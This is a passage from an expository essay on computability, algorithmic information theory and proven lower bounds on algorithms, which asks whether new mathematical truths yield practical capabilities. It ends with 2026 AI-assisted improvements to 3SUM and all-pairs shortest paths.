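You can find the state of an irreducible process at any given step by running it. But some questions about physical systems, such as the one Kiefer raised about energy gaps, can't be answered by any general method. A quantum system has an energy gap, called a spectral gap, if moving it out of its lowest-energy state takes at least some fixed amount of energy, however large the system is. Whether a material has a gap affects how it changes from one phase to another. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can determine, for every system of interacting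 quantum particles, whether it has a gap.

Their proof turns the halting problem into a problem in physics. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, outline the steps of this proof and of a later one for one-dimensional chains of particles. The interactions are chosen so that the lowest-energy state encodes the run of a Turing machine and has a slightly different energy if the machine halts. Repeating the run in many parts of the system amplifies this difference, and further interactions make the spectral gap depend on it. The chains have a gap if the machine runs for ever and none if it halts. Anyone who could always determine whether there is a gap could therefore solve the halting problem.

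This requires extremely precise interactions. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia prove that adding a certain energy term, however weak, makes the problem decidable for those chains, because a computer then has to check only chains up to a fixed length. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for the original two-dimensional systems, which have a more rigid structure.

Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, studied infinite systems without edges. They proved that the general problem is undecidable there too, but they found an algorithm that computes upper limits on the gap for any given model. With enough computing, the limits come as close to the true value as you like, though no general formula gives the amount needed. For the kagome antiferromagnet, a model of a magnet on a lattice of triangles and hexagons, they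 showed that the gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbors. Physicists still don't know whether this model has a gap at all, but the limit is a definite result about a particular system, obtained even though the general problem is undecidable.

*Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) shows that a flat table with fixed walls can also be designed so that a single moving ball carries out any computation. The ball's starting position encodes a Turing machine's tape, and its bounces off the walls simulate reading, writing and moving the head. The ball's motion repeats if and only if the computation halts, in which case the ball hits a wall head-on and retraces its path. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every starting position, whether the ball's motion repeats.

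The design needs infinitely many ever finer zigzags in the walls. If the strip of starting positions is a meter wide, the wall segments for position 10 on the tape are already narrower than a proton. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) found steady flows of a viscous fluid that can compute in a similar sense. The fluid fills a curved space that they deform for the purpose, and they acknowledge that small disturbances can easily disrupt such computation.

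### Müller's objection and the choice of designs

These theorems rule out a universal method for predicting designs, but the physicist Markus Müller argues that they are not limits on science. In *Undecidability and unpredictability* (2020), he compares them to the long attempt to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from Euclid's other axioms. The attempt failed because the other axioms are true of several geometries, and the postulate holds in only some of them. Müller thinks there was no hidden answer to find, and that learning this was a discovery. He treats Gödel's independent statements the same way.

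By analogy, he suggests that the results of some quantum measurements are unpredictable because there is no fact to know beforehand. This limit on prediction gives cryptographers a new capability. Two people can derive a secret key from measurements on entangled particles and, if the correlations pass a certain test, be confident that no eavesdropper knew the key in advance.

Müller's account fits halting less well, because whether a machine halts has a definite answer even if no one has a method for finding it. Suppose a machine never halts but our axioms don't prove this. We could add the false axiom that it does halt without creating a contradiction, but the machine would still run forever.

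Engineers mostly avoid computational irreducibility by choosing designs whose behavior they can predict. Wolfram notes that most existing engineering relies on reducible systems for this reason. An engineer designing a bridge must be able to calculate its loads but doesn't need a theory of every possible arrangement of steel. When engineers can't calculate how a design will behave, they can often build a prototype and test it.

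This caution is a disadvantage if the best design for some purpose is one that nobody can predict. Finding that design may require a search, and Wolfram warns that searching among simple programs for a particular behavior can take an irreducibly large amount of work. He recommends studying what many programs do and looking for uses afterwards, but that doesn't guarantee success either. Irreducibility could therefore leave some possible capabilities too hard to find, which is one of the ways Bostrom thought his completion conjecture could fail.

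Undecidability does guarantee that methods of prediction can always be improved. People can always extend a correct method for showing that programs run forever, but they can never complete it, as with Gödel's series of added axioms. These improvements bring new capabilities only if some of the designs they cover can do things that no design already within reach can do.

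## Why most mathematical truths are useless

An endless supply of truths adds little to a civilization's powers if nearly all of them are useless. One reason to think they are is that most strings of symbols have no pattern anyone could exploit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits measures how much pattern it has. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string will print it.

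The exact figure depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant. You can run a program from one language in another by putting a fixed-length translator in front of it.

Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are too few short programs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits. Shortening one by 10 bits or more takes a program of at most 90 bits, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁰ = 2⁹¹ − 1 such programs. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 512 of the strings can be shortened that much. Fewer than 1 in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) gives the general rule that among strings of n bits, at least a share 1 − 2⁻ᵐ have a complexity of n − m or more.

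File compression works because the files people keep are not typical strings. Texts repeat the same words, and photographs contain large areas of similar color. Mathematicians call a string random if it can't be compressed, however it was made.

### Chaitin's theorem and Omega

For every random string, there is a true statement that no program much shorter than the string prints it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin (1974) showed that a formal theory can prove hardly any of these statements. Each theory has a fixed bound, and it can't prove that any particular string's complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints it) is above that bound.

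The proof resembles the puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words", a phrase that names the number in under twenty words. Suppose a theory proves only true statements about complexity. We write a program that searches the theory's proofs for one showing that some string has a complexity greater than L, and then prints that string. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) explains that the program needs only a fixed number of bits, plus about log L bits to write down L. If L is large enough, the program is shorter than L bits. A successful search would then print a string with a program shorter than the string's complexity, which is impossible, so the theory contains no such proof.

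The bound need not be high. As the 215-state machine shows, a program that searches ZF's proofs can be very short, and one that looks for proofs about complexity might take a kilobyte or two. Suppose the bound for ZF is 16,000 bits. If you toss a coin 100,000 times, the probability that the results have a complexity of 20,000 bits or less is below 1 in 2⁷⁹⁹⁹⁹. You can therefore be practically certain that their complexity is above 20,000 bits, but ZF can't prove it. Nobody is worse off without the proof, though. Someone who wants an unguessable password needs a fair coin and a way to keep the result secret, but doesn't need a theorem about the particular tosses.

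Chaitin's *From Philosophy to Program Size* (2003) also describes a number, Omega, that packs a vast amount of mathematical information into very few digits. He starts from the fact that the answers to many questions about whether programs halt together contain little information. If you have 1,000 programs and know exactly how many of them halt, you can run them all side by side until that many have stopped. The rest will run forever. The count takes only about 10 bits to write down, so about 10 bits are enough to answer all 1,000 questions.

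Omega extends this trick to all programs at once. It is the probability that a computer halts if we choose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. The programs must be written so that none is the beginning of another, which lets the computer recognize where a program ends. A program of k bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and Omega is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt:

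Ω = Σ 2⁻ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ⁽ᵖ⁾, over every program p that halts.

We can use the first n binary digits of Omega to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. Suppose Omega begins 0.101 in binary, so it lies between 5/8 and 3/4. We run all programs side by side, and whenever one halts we add its probability to a running total. Eventually the total reaches 5/8. If a program of three bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 1/8 and bring the total to at least 3/4, but Omega is less than 3/4. So any program of three bits or fewer that is still running at that point will never halt.

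The first few thousand digits of Omega would fit on a sheet of paper, and they would settle Goldbach's conjecture along with every other conjecture for which a short program can search for a counterexample. But extracting the answers would take far too long. If we could calculate an upper limit on how long the total takes to reach the first n digits, we could solve the halting problem without knowing Omega, by running every program for that long and seeing which had stopped. Turing's theorem rules this out, so the time needed grows faster than any computable function, as the busy beaver numbers do. In *Computation and Civilization*, the physicist Charles Bennett (2013) uses the term "irony of inscrutability" for this kind of predicament, in which we have information but too little computing power to use it.

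The digits are also very hard to get. A formal theory can determine only finitely many of them. Calude, Dinneen and Shu, in *Computing a Glimpse of Randomness*, found the first 64 for one particular computer, but only by settling whether programs of up to 84 bits halt. They therefore had to answer the halting questions first and could not use the digits to answer them.

Chaitin suggests that one could measure the progress of mathematics by how many digits of Omega people can determine. He adds that this has nothing to do with scientific progress, and believes the whole theory of program size has no practical applications.

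### The share of truths that a theory proves

Chaitin's theorem covers statements about complexity. Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, extended the idea to all sentences. They concluded that, as n grows, the probability of a theory proving a true sentence of length n tends to zero, while the probability that a sentence of length n is true stays above a fixed positive level.

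Their argument counts sentences among all strings of n symbols, most of which are gibberish. A theorem must be grammatical, which makes it slightly more compressible than a typical string of the same length. As n grows, the share of strings compressible enough to be theorems tends to zero. To count true sentences, they use statements of the form "string x has complexity greater than m", with m fixed. These are true for every long enough x, and each is only a few symbols longer than x, so they make up a fixed share of all long strings.

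However, this result depends on how we count. For any sentence φ, a theory can prove "0 = 0 or φ", which is only a few symbols longer than φ. Suppose the language lets us insert any string x into a sentence by adding a small fixed number of symbols, as the second half of the argument requires. Then sentences of the form "0 = 0 or x has a complexity greater than m" also make up a fixed share of all long strings. All of them are provable, so the provable share can't tend to zero.

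*Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) gives a version that avoids this problem by using sentences of the form "string x can't be compressed to half its length." Nearly all such sentences about long strings are true, but a theory can prove only finitely many of them. So for any sufficiently great length, at least a fixed positive share of the sentences of that length are true but unprovable.

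Counting a theory's theorems or its unprovable truths doesn't measure how useful they are. For any statement φ, "0 = 0 or φ" is provable but tells us nothing about φ, so the theorems include at least as many uninformative statements as the unprovable truths do.

### Objections to Chaitin's reading

Chaitin thought his theorem showed that axioms contain a limited amount of information, and that no theorem derived from them can contain much more. He compared information to weight, saying that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. If this were right, a civilization that never changed its axioms could obtain only a limited amount of mathematical information, however long it kept proving theorems. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports that Michiel van Lambalgen and Don Fallis both criticized this reading.

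The most detailed attack, Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), points out that even simple axioms yield arbitrarily complex theorems. For example, Peano arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n, and if n has a million random digits, no short program can print that theorem. Chaitin's theorem limits the complexity that a theory can prove a string to have, not the complexity of the theory's theorems. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) likewise notes that Chaitin's later, more careful wording merely restates his theorem and is far from the original principle.

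Complicated axioms need not be powerful either. Raatikainen imagines a theory whose axioms are an enormous, patternless list of equations such as 7 = 7 and 4,012 = 4,012. The theory is very complex, but the single axiom "everything equals itself" proves every equation on the list.

Raatikainen also showed that the lowest bound for which Chaitin's theorem holds depends on how one numbers the possible programs. With a contrived numbering, it is zero for Robinson arithmetic, ZFC and every sound theory in between. Raatikainen grants that such numberings are bizarre, but he argues that there is no special reason to treat any one numbering as the right one. Chaitin answers such worries by saying that a change of programming language alters complexities only by a constant. That is a good reply when the strings are very long, but the bound in his theorem is itself a constant, so a change of language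 can alter it substantially.

Chaitin also says that the digits of Omega are "true for no reason", because nobody can derive them from anything simpler. Raatikainen objected in a mailing-list post, *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, that many short and beautiful theorems also follow only from axioms more complex than the theorems themselves. He thought it preposterous to call those theorems true for no reason.

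Some short, orderly truths are even harder to prove than the random digits of Omega. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, observes that a program can guess each digit and reach the right answer after finitely many corrections, although nobody can tell which correction is the last. He then considers adding to PA every true statement of the form "this program never halts". The enlarged theory would settle every digit of Omega, but it still couldn't prove Paris and Harrington's theorem about large parties.

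Chaitin's mathematics still holds, but these objections undermine the idea that a fixed set of axioms must run out of useful theorems once people have extracted some fixed amount of information from it.

### What makes a truth useful

A truth can be random and still be useful. The two secret primes behind an encryption key may look random, but anyone who learns them can read the messages. They are useful because they have only a few hundred digits each, a computer can use them in a fraction of a second, and somebody wants to read the messages. In general, a useful truth must be short enough to state, quick enough to apply and relevant to a goal.

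Most truths fail at least one of these tests. A string of 10¹⁰⁰ bits is too long for anyone to store, and most such strings have no shorter description. The first few thousand digits of Omega are short and would interest any mathematician, but applying them would take far too much computation. The fact that a particular 100-bit string can't be shortened by 10 bits is short enough, but hardly anyone has a use for it.

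Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth to distinguish information that saves work from information that is merely random. A string is deep if the plausible ways of producing it all take a long time. In Bennett, *Complexity in the Universe*, the definition again uses a computer with a program chosen by coin tosses. Let P(x) be the probability that it prints the string x and halts, and let Pₜ(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep, with b bits of confidence, if

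Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

If b = 20 and the computer prints x, the chance that it took t steps or fewer is less than one in a million.

A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the program that contains them only has to copy them out. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because every known short program that calculates them has to do a lot of work. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes Bennett's most practical example, a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from repeating the calculations.

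Two objects can contain the same information but differ greatly in depth. Omega's digits and a complete list of which programs halt determine each other, but the list is deep, while Omega is random and therefore shallow. You can look up a program in the list and read off whether it halts. To work that out from Omega, you have to run programs until the running total for those that have halted matches enough of Omega's digits.

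Depth is also hard to create. Under what Bennett calls the slow growth law, no fast process can turn a shallow string into a deep one, except with a very small probability, so somebody has to do the work that a table saves its later users. Depth makes an object useful only if somebody wants that work done, although *Feasible Depth* describes depth as a measure of an object's "useful information content". Forty digits of pi are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of an atom, so engineers don't need the second million digits, even though a table of them would save a long calculation.

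Depth can also depend on what someone already knows. If the secret primes were chosen by coin tosses, they are shallow on their own. But anyone with the public key has their product, and a short program could find the primes by factoring it. Every published method for doing this on an ordinary computer would take far too long. The primes therefore appear to be deep given the public key, and learning them saves an eavesdropper an enormous amount of work.

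Most truths are useless, but the useful ones can still be numerous. If only one in every 2⁹⁰⁰ thousand-bit strings expressed a useful truth, there would still be 2¹⁰⁰ useful strings, or about 10³⁰. A civilization that can't handle statements above a certain length has finitely many to choose from, but that limit comes from its storage and computing power rather than from randomness, and it rises as those grow.

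Without such a limit, a collection can be infinite even if its share of the whole shrinks to zero. One in a thousand of the first million whole numbers is a perfect square, and only one in a million of the first trillion, but there are infinitely many squares. Useful truths might likewise become rarer without ever running out, or there might be only finitely many of them. Counting random strings can't determine which, because the count doesn't take into account how truths can be used.

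## Proven limits on how good an algorithm can be

One kind of useful discovery is a way to do a fixed task in fewer steps, and mathematicians can sometimes prove how much room for improvement is left. They do this by proving a lower bound, which shows that every algorithm for a problem, within a stated model of computation, needs at least a certain amount of some resource. Erickson (2013) warns in the lecture notes *Lower Bounds* that proving a lower bound is much harder than finding a fast algorithm, because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

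### The comparisons that sorting needs

Suppose we must put three names in alphabetical order and can only compare two at a time. There are six possible orders, and each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons have at most four combinations of results. With only two comparisons, at least two of the six orders would produce the same results, and the algorithm would treat them alike and get one wrong. Any correct method therefore needs at least three comparisons for some orders.

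The same argument works for any number of items. A list of n different items has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and d comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵈ of them. So d must be at least log₂(n!), which is roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n. For a million items, this comes to 18,488,885 comparisons. Merge sort never needs more than 18,951,425, so no method that works by comparing items can improve on merge sort's worst case by more than about 2.4%.

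Even for short lists, the exact minimum number of comparisons needed for sorting is hard to find. Counting the possible orders of 16 items shows that sorting them takes at least 45 comparisons, but *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) proves that the minimum is 46. That result completed the list of exact minimums for up to 22 items.

For other problems, counting the possible answers gives a much weaker bound. Finding the smallest of four items takes three comparisons, because each of the other three items must turn out to be the larger one in at least one comparison before we can rule it out. Counting the four possible answers shows only that at least two comparisons are needed. *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (2026) uses this example to explain why its proof needs more than simple counting. York University's lecture slides *Lower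 Bounds* (2019) state that there are "virtually no known general techniques" for proving lower bounds, so researchers have to devise a method for each problem.

### Escaping a bound by changing the model

The sorting bound applies only to algorithms that order items only by comparing them with each other. Radix sort uses the digits of each number instead. To sort 32, 15, 12 and 35, we first put them into piles by their last digit and collect the piles in order, which gives 32, 12, 15, 35. We then repeat this with the first digit, keeping the order within each pile, and get 12, 15, 32, 35. Sorting a million six-digit numbers this way takes six passes, or six million placements, and no comparisons.

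Radix sort avoids the comparison bound, but it is still limited by having to read every number. A program that handles one item at a time needs at least a million steps to read a million items. Merge sort makes about 19 million comparisons to sort that many, so even a perfect replacement would need at least about a twentieth as many steps.

A model can also be too permissive to be informative. Erickson considers finding the largest item in a list when the algorithm may ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the largest item is in an odd-numbered place. Twenty questions are enough for a million items, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, but no computer can answer such a question in one step. If the algorithm can only compare items, it needs 999,999 comparisons.

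Researchers can also keep improving an algorithm on measures that a bound doesn't cover. *Near-Optimal In-Place Sorting* (2026) describes a sorting method that uses hardly any memory beyond the list itself. Earlier methods of this kind used about n log n comparisons plus an excess that grew like n log log n. The new method almost always keeps the excess proportional to n, and the number of times it moves items also stays proportional to n. This settled an open problem, but the improvement is small because log log n is only about 4 for a million items and the main term, n log n, is unchanged.

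### A limit on quantum search

Quantum computers are also exempt from some bounds on ordinary computers, but they have proven limits of their own. Suppose an attacker wants the secret key to an encrypted message and can find it only by testing possible keys. With N possible keys, an ordinary computer needs about N/2 tests on average. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm needs about (π/4)√N on a quantum computer.

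Grover's algorithm works on a combination of all the keys at once. Each key has a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude is the probability that a measurement will return that key. Every amplitude starts at 1/√N. Each round of the algorithm tests the whole combination and adjusts it, which at first raises the correct key's amplitude by about 2/√N. After a number of rounds proportional to √N, that amplitude is close to 1 and a measurement will almost certainly return the correct key.

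Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that a quantum algorithm needs on the order of √N tests to reliably find the one correct key among N. An algorithm that makes T tests has to spread them over all N keys, so some keys get only a small share. For such a key, changing whether it is the correct one alters the computer's final state by at most about 2T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, this change is too small for the final measurement to reliably reveal the key.

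The table shows how long a search would take at a billion tests a second, which is a generous assumption for a quantum computer:

| Key length | Ordinary computer, on average | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 1.1 years | 0.2 seconds |
| 128 bits | 5 × 10²¹ years | 460 years |
| 256 bits | 2 × 10⁶⁰ years | 8 × 10²¹ years |

Doubling the key length from 128 to 256 bits therefore more than cancels the quantum computer's advantage. Christof Zalka showed in 1999 that dividing the search among a million quantum computers makes it only about a thousand times faster, so the 128-bit search would still take nearly six months.

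All this assumes that the attacker can only test keys. Someone who found a pattern in the cipher itself could avoid the bound, just as radix sort avoids the bound on comparisons.

### Harder problems without end

There is no hardest problem that computers can solve. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that with enough extra time a computer can always solve problems that it couldn't solve within the original limit. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in O(n³) steps but not in O(n²). The same is true for n⁴ and n³, and for 3ⁿ and 2ⁿ.

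The proof uses the same trick as Turing's proof about halting. Let D be a program that takes the text of another program, n symbols long, and spends up to n³ steps running that program on the program's own text. If the other program gives an answer in that time, D gives the opposite answer. Now suppose that some program P always gave the same answers as D but took only O(n²) steps. We could add instructions that do nothing to P until its text was long enough for D to finish running it within n³ steps. Given this text as input, D would give the opposite answer to P, so P can't always agree with D.

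This gives an endless supply of harder problems, but nobody needs to know what D will answer. Some problems that people care about are also provably hard. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that working out who wins at chess, generalized to n-by-n boards, is as hard as any problem that takes exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of n). This bound doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis, but it describes how the difficulty grows with the board's size and doesn't apply to the ordinary 64-square board.

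Problems like these also limit what more computing power can achieve. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n, a computer a million times faster can handle inputs only about 20 units larger in the same time.

### Programs that can always be improved

For some functions, there is no best program even in principle. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that however large a speed-up you ask for, there is a function f for which every program can be sped up that much. Suppose you ask for an exponential speed-up. Then for every program P that computes f, there is another program Q that also computes f, such that

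2^(steps taken by Q on input n) ≤ steps taken by P on input n,

for every n above some starting point. The same applies to Q, so the improvements never end.

To define such a function, Blum used a procedure that goes through a list of all programs and cancels those that run too fast. It cancels a program by making f differ from the program's output on some input, so the program doesn't compute f. Programs near the start of the list get a much longer time limit, so checking them is most of the work. But the procedure cancels each program at most once. If we had a table recording which of the first 100 programs it cancels, and on which inputs, we could skip checking them and compute f much faster. A table for the first 200 programs would allow a faster method still.

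The difficulty is making the tables. To know that a table is complete, we would have to know that the remaining programs on it will never be canceled, and no general method can determine whether they will be. Blum later proved that no algorithm can turn every program for such a function into a sufficiently faster one.

These endless improvements would be of little use even if we could find them. A program takes a whole number of steps on any one input, so that number can't keep shrinking forever. Each improvement in an endless series must therefore speed up only inputs above some size, and that size must grow without limit as the series continues. A civilization that never uses inputs above a certain size would benefit from only finitely many of the improvements.

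Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing, follows a similar pattern. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd showed in 1982 that, within a broad class of methods, any algorithm for multiplying large n × n matrices can be replaced by one whose running time grows slightly more slowly. But the answer has n² entries, so no method can take fewer than about n² steps. The exponent of n in the running time can keep falling forever without dropping below 2, which is saturation in the sense defined earlier.

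### A universal search that is already nearly optimal

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a single algorithm that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor, for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (2026) summarizes the result and mentions a small additional running time that grows in proportion to the length of the input.

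Factoring a large number is a good example, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Levin's algorithm runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they print. A k-bit program gets about 2⁻ᵏ of the computer's time, and as with Omega, the shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. If some k-bit program factors the number in t steps, Levin's algorithm will find the factors in about 2ᵏ × t steps, plus the time for checking.

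The factor 2ᵏ doesn't depend on the number being factored, so O notation leaves it out. By that measure, people have had an optimal factoring algorithm since 1973. But if the fastest factoring program is 10,000 bits long, slightly more than a kilobyte, Levin's search could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, times as long. Levin's search can therefore be optimal in this sense but useless in practice, and almost all of the practical gain could come from finding the fastest program itself, which would remove that factor.

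Levin's result doesn't contradict Blum's, because we have no quick way to check a proposed value of Blum's function. Marcus Hutter later described an algorithm for any well-defined problem. It takes at most about five times as long as any program with a provable, quickly computable time limit, plus the time needed to compute that limit and a fixed start-up time. The algorithm spends the start-up time searching through possible proofs, which again takes far too long for practical use.

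### How many textbook problems are finished

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to measure how much algorithms have improved across computer science. They used courses at 20 leading universities to choose 11 areas, then took one textbook from each area for each decade since the 1960s where one existed, for a total of 57. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, each covering a single problem, and traced the improvements through more than 1,137 research papers. They counted only exact algorithms and only asymptotic improvements in the worst case.

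One family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive entries with the largest total in a list of gains and losses. In 1977 the obvious method took about n³ steps for a list of n entries. Improvements brought this down to n², then n log n and finally, in 1982, n. For a million entries at a billion steps a second, they cut the time from about 32 years to a thousandth of a second. But every algorithm has to read the whole list, so no algorithm can improve on n steps by more than a constant factor.

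Most families changed far less. About half had little or no improvement, while 14% improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. The results depend heavily on the size of the problem:

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
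| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

These averages don't show how irregular progress is. A family may improve enormously in a few years and then not change for decades. Sherry and Thompson found the same three medians in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier version of the survey that grouped the problems differently, into 128 families. They also counted steps more exactly for about two-thirds of the families and found that ignoring constant factors made little difference, though they mention fast matrix multiplication as an important exception.

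Progress has slowed since the 1970s, when about a third of the existing families improved. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), a master's thesis supervised by Thompson, reports that this share had fallen to 7% by the 2010s. Liu searched for lower bounds on the same 113 problems to find out whether researchers were running out of possible improvements. She concluded that 64% of the families already had asymptotically optimal algorithms, and that another 15% could improve only by a factor that grows more slowly than n.

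The 64% includes problems whose algorithms are optimal only in a loose sense. Liu counts algorithms for NP-hard problems as optimal, such as those for the traveling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. These problems have no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which would mean that a computer can find solutions in polynomial time whenever it can check them in polynomial time. But even if P and NP differ, much faster exponential algorithms may exist. Reducing the time from 2ⁿ to 1.1ⁿ steps would leave a problem in the same category, although for n = 100 it would cut the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 14,000.

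The survey draws on textbooks, and Liu acknowledges that textbook problems have probably had more attention than most, so they are more likely to be finished. A survey of existing problem families also can't show how many useful problems nobody has formulated yet.

Later surveys extended the sample to 118 families. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 80% had never had an asymptotic improvement in memory use. In most cases there was little to gain, because 84% already need working memory at most proportional to the size of the input.

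Rome and colleagues repeat Liu's figure of 64% for running time, but *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of problems with optimal algorithms at "around half". It cites both Liu's thesis and a 2023 follow-up, which Algorithm Wiki's *Research* page still lists as a working paper.

Li and colleagues also examined the gains from accepting approximate answers. An exact solution to one traveling salesman problem with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes, finding a route at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. But only about a fifth of the 118 problems have benefited from approximation. Many others have yes-or-no answers, and it is not obvious how such an answer could be approximately right.

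### How few bounds are unconditional

Many of the bounds in Liu's table are just the time it takes to read the input. Such a bound is enough to show that a linear-time algorithm is optimal, and 32 of the families have one, but it proves very little about a problem whose best known algorithm is slow. About 15% of the bounds, including every one in the survey from after the 2000s, depend on unproved conjectures.

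One of the conjectures, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, holds roughly that no algorithm for deciding whether a logical formula can be true is much faster than trying every combination of true and false for its variables. If it is correct, finding the fewest edits that turn one string of n letters into another takes about n² steps, which would make a method from 1968 essentially optimal. But conjectured limits can fail, as two well-known ones did in 2026.

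Researchers can also apply a conditional bound to the wrong version of a problem. Liu lists a bound of n² for maximum flow, the problem of finding how much a network of pipes can carry. In 2022 Li Chen and five colleagues published an algorithm for it that takes almost linear time. The paper Liu cites is about harder versions, such as keeping the answer up to date while the network changes.

For factoring, the only proven minimum Liu lists is the time needed to read the number. Known methods take far longer on ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that such computers need that much time.

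## When a faster algorithm changes what can be done

In October 2026, AI models disproved three conjectures that computer scientists had long used to argue that nobody could make certain algorithms much faster. If major mathematical discoveries reliably bring new capabilities, these disproofs should have done so.

### Two exponents that fell slightly

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that cancel it. Suppose the list is −7, −3, 1, 2, 6 and we have reached −3, so the other two must add up to 3. We start with the smallest and largest of the rest, −7 and 6. Their sum is too small, so we move up from −7 to 1. Now 1 + 6 is too large, so we move down from 6 to 2, and 1 + 2 = 3. Each number takes at most about n steps, so the whole search takes about n²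 steps.

The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of towns on a map of n towns. A standard method takes each town in turn and checks, for every pair, whether a route through that town is shorter than the best one found so far. This takes about n³ steps.

Decades of work had sped up both methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, and many researchers conjectured that the exponents 2 and 3 were the lowest possible. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both conjectures with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

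The algorithm calculates selected entries of a matrix product. Multiplying a table with N rows and D columns by one with D rows and N columns gives N² entries, each a sum of D products. If we want only N²/√D of the entries, working them out one by one takes about N²√D steps. The best earlier alternative was to calculate all N² entries. Claude modified Don Coppersmith's 1982 method to skip operations needed only for unwanted entries, which reduces the total to about N²/D^0.063 steps. This bound holds only when D is at most N^(1/18). Even if N is 10¹⁸, D can be at most 10, and at D = 10 the new total is only about 14% below N².

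Researchers already knew how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into this kind of matrix problem. They had used the translations as evidence that the matrix problem was hard, but the translations also turn a fast algorithm for it into fast algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

If we ignore constant factors, the new exponents make 3SUM faster by a factor of n^0.0008 and shortest paths faster by n^0.0005:

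| Numbers or towns, n | Gain for 3SUM | Gain for shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 1 trillion | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 10⁸⁰ (atoms in the observable universe) | 16% | 10% |
| Size needed to double the speed | 10³⁷⁶ | 10⁶⁰² |

At a billion steps a second, the textbook method would take about 32 million years to search a trillion numbers, and the new one about 31 million. Even this comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because earlier researchers had already sped up 3SUM by factors that grow like powers of log n. A factor of log₂ n alone is larger than the new method's speedup of n^0.0008 until n reaches about 10⁵³⁰⁰.

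The conjectures ruled out any reduction in the exponent, so even one too small to be useful would refute them. Still, their refutation removed a reason to think that useful savings were impossible. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests conjecturing instead that nobody can get 3SUM below n^1.5, "at least until AI gives" an algorithm that does. An algorithm that reached n^1.5 with a modest constant factor would search a trillion numbers in about 32 years instead of 32 million years, and a million numbers in a second instead of 17 minutes. No known theorem rules out such an algorithm for ordinary computers.

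Some problems that had seemed hard because of 3SUM may be hard for another reason. One is determining whether a rod can move between two positions among n straight walls. A fast algorithm for this problem would give a fast one for 3SUM, but not the other way round, so the new result doesn't help with the rod. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (Fischer, 2026) shows that the rod problem still takes about n² steps if another conjecture holds, namely that for some fixed k of at least 4, finding k equally spaced numbers in a set of whole numbers up to N takes about N² steps.

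### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

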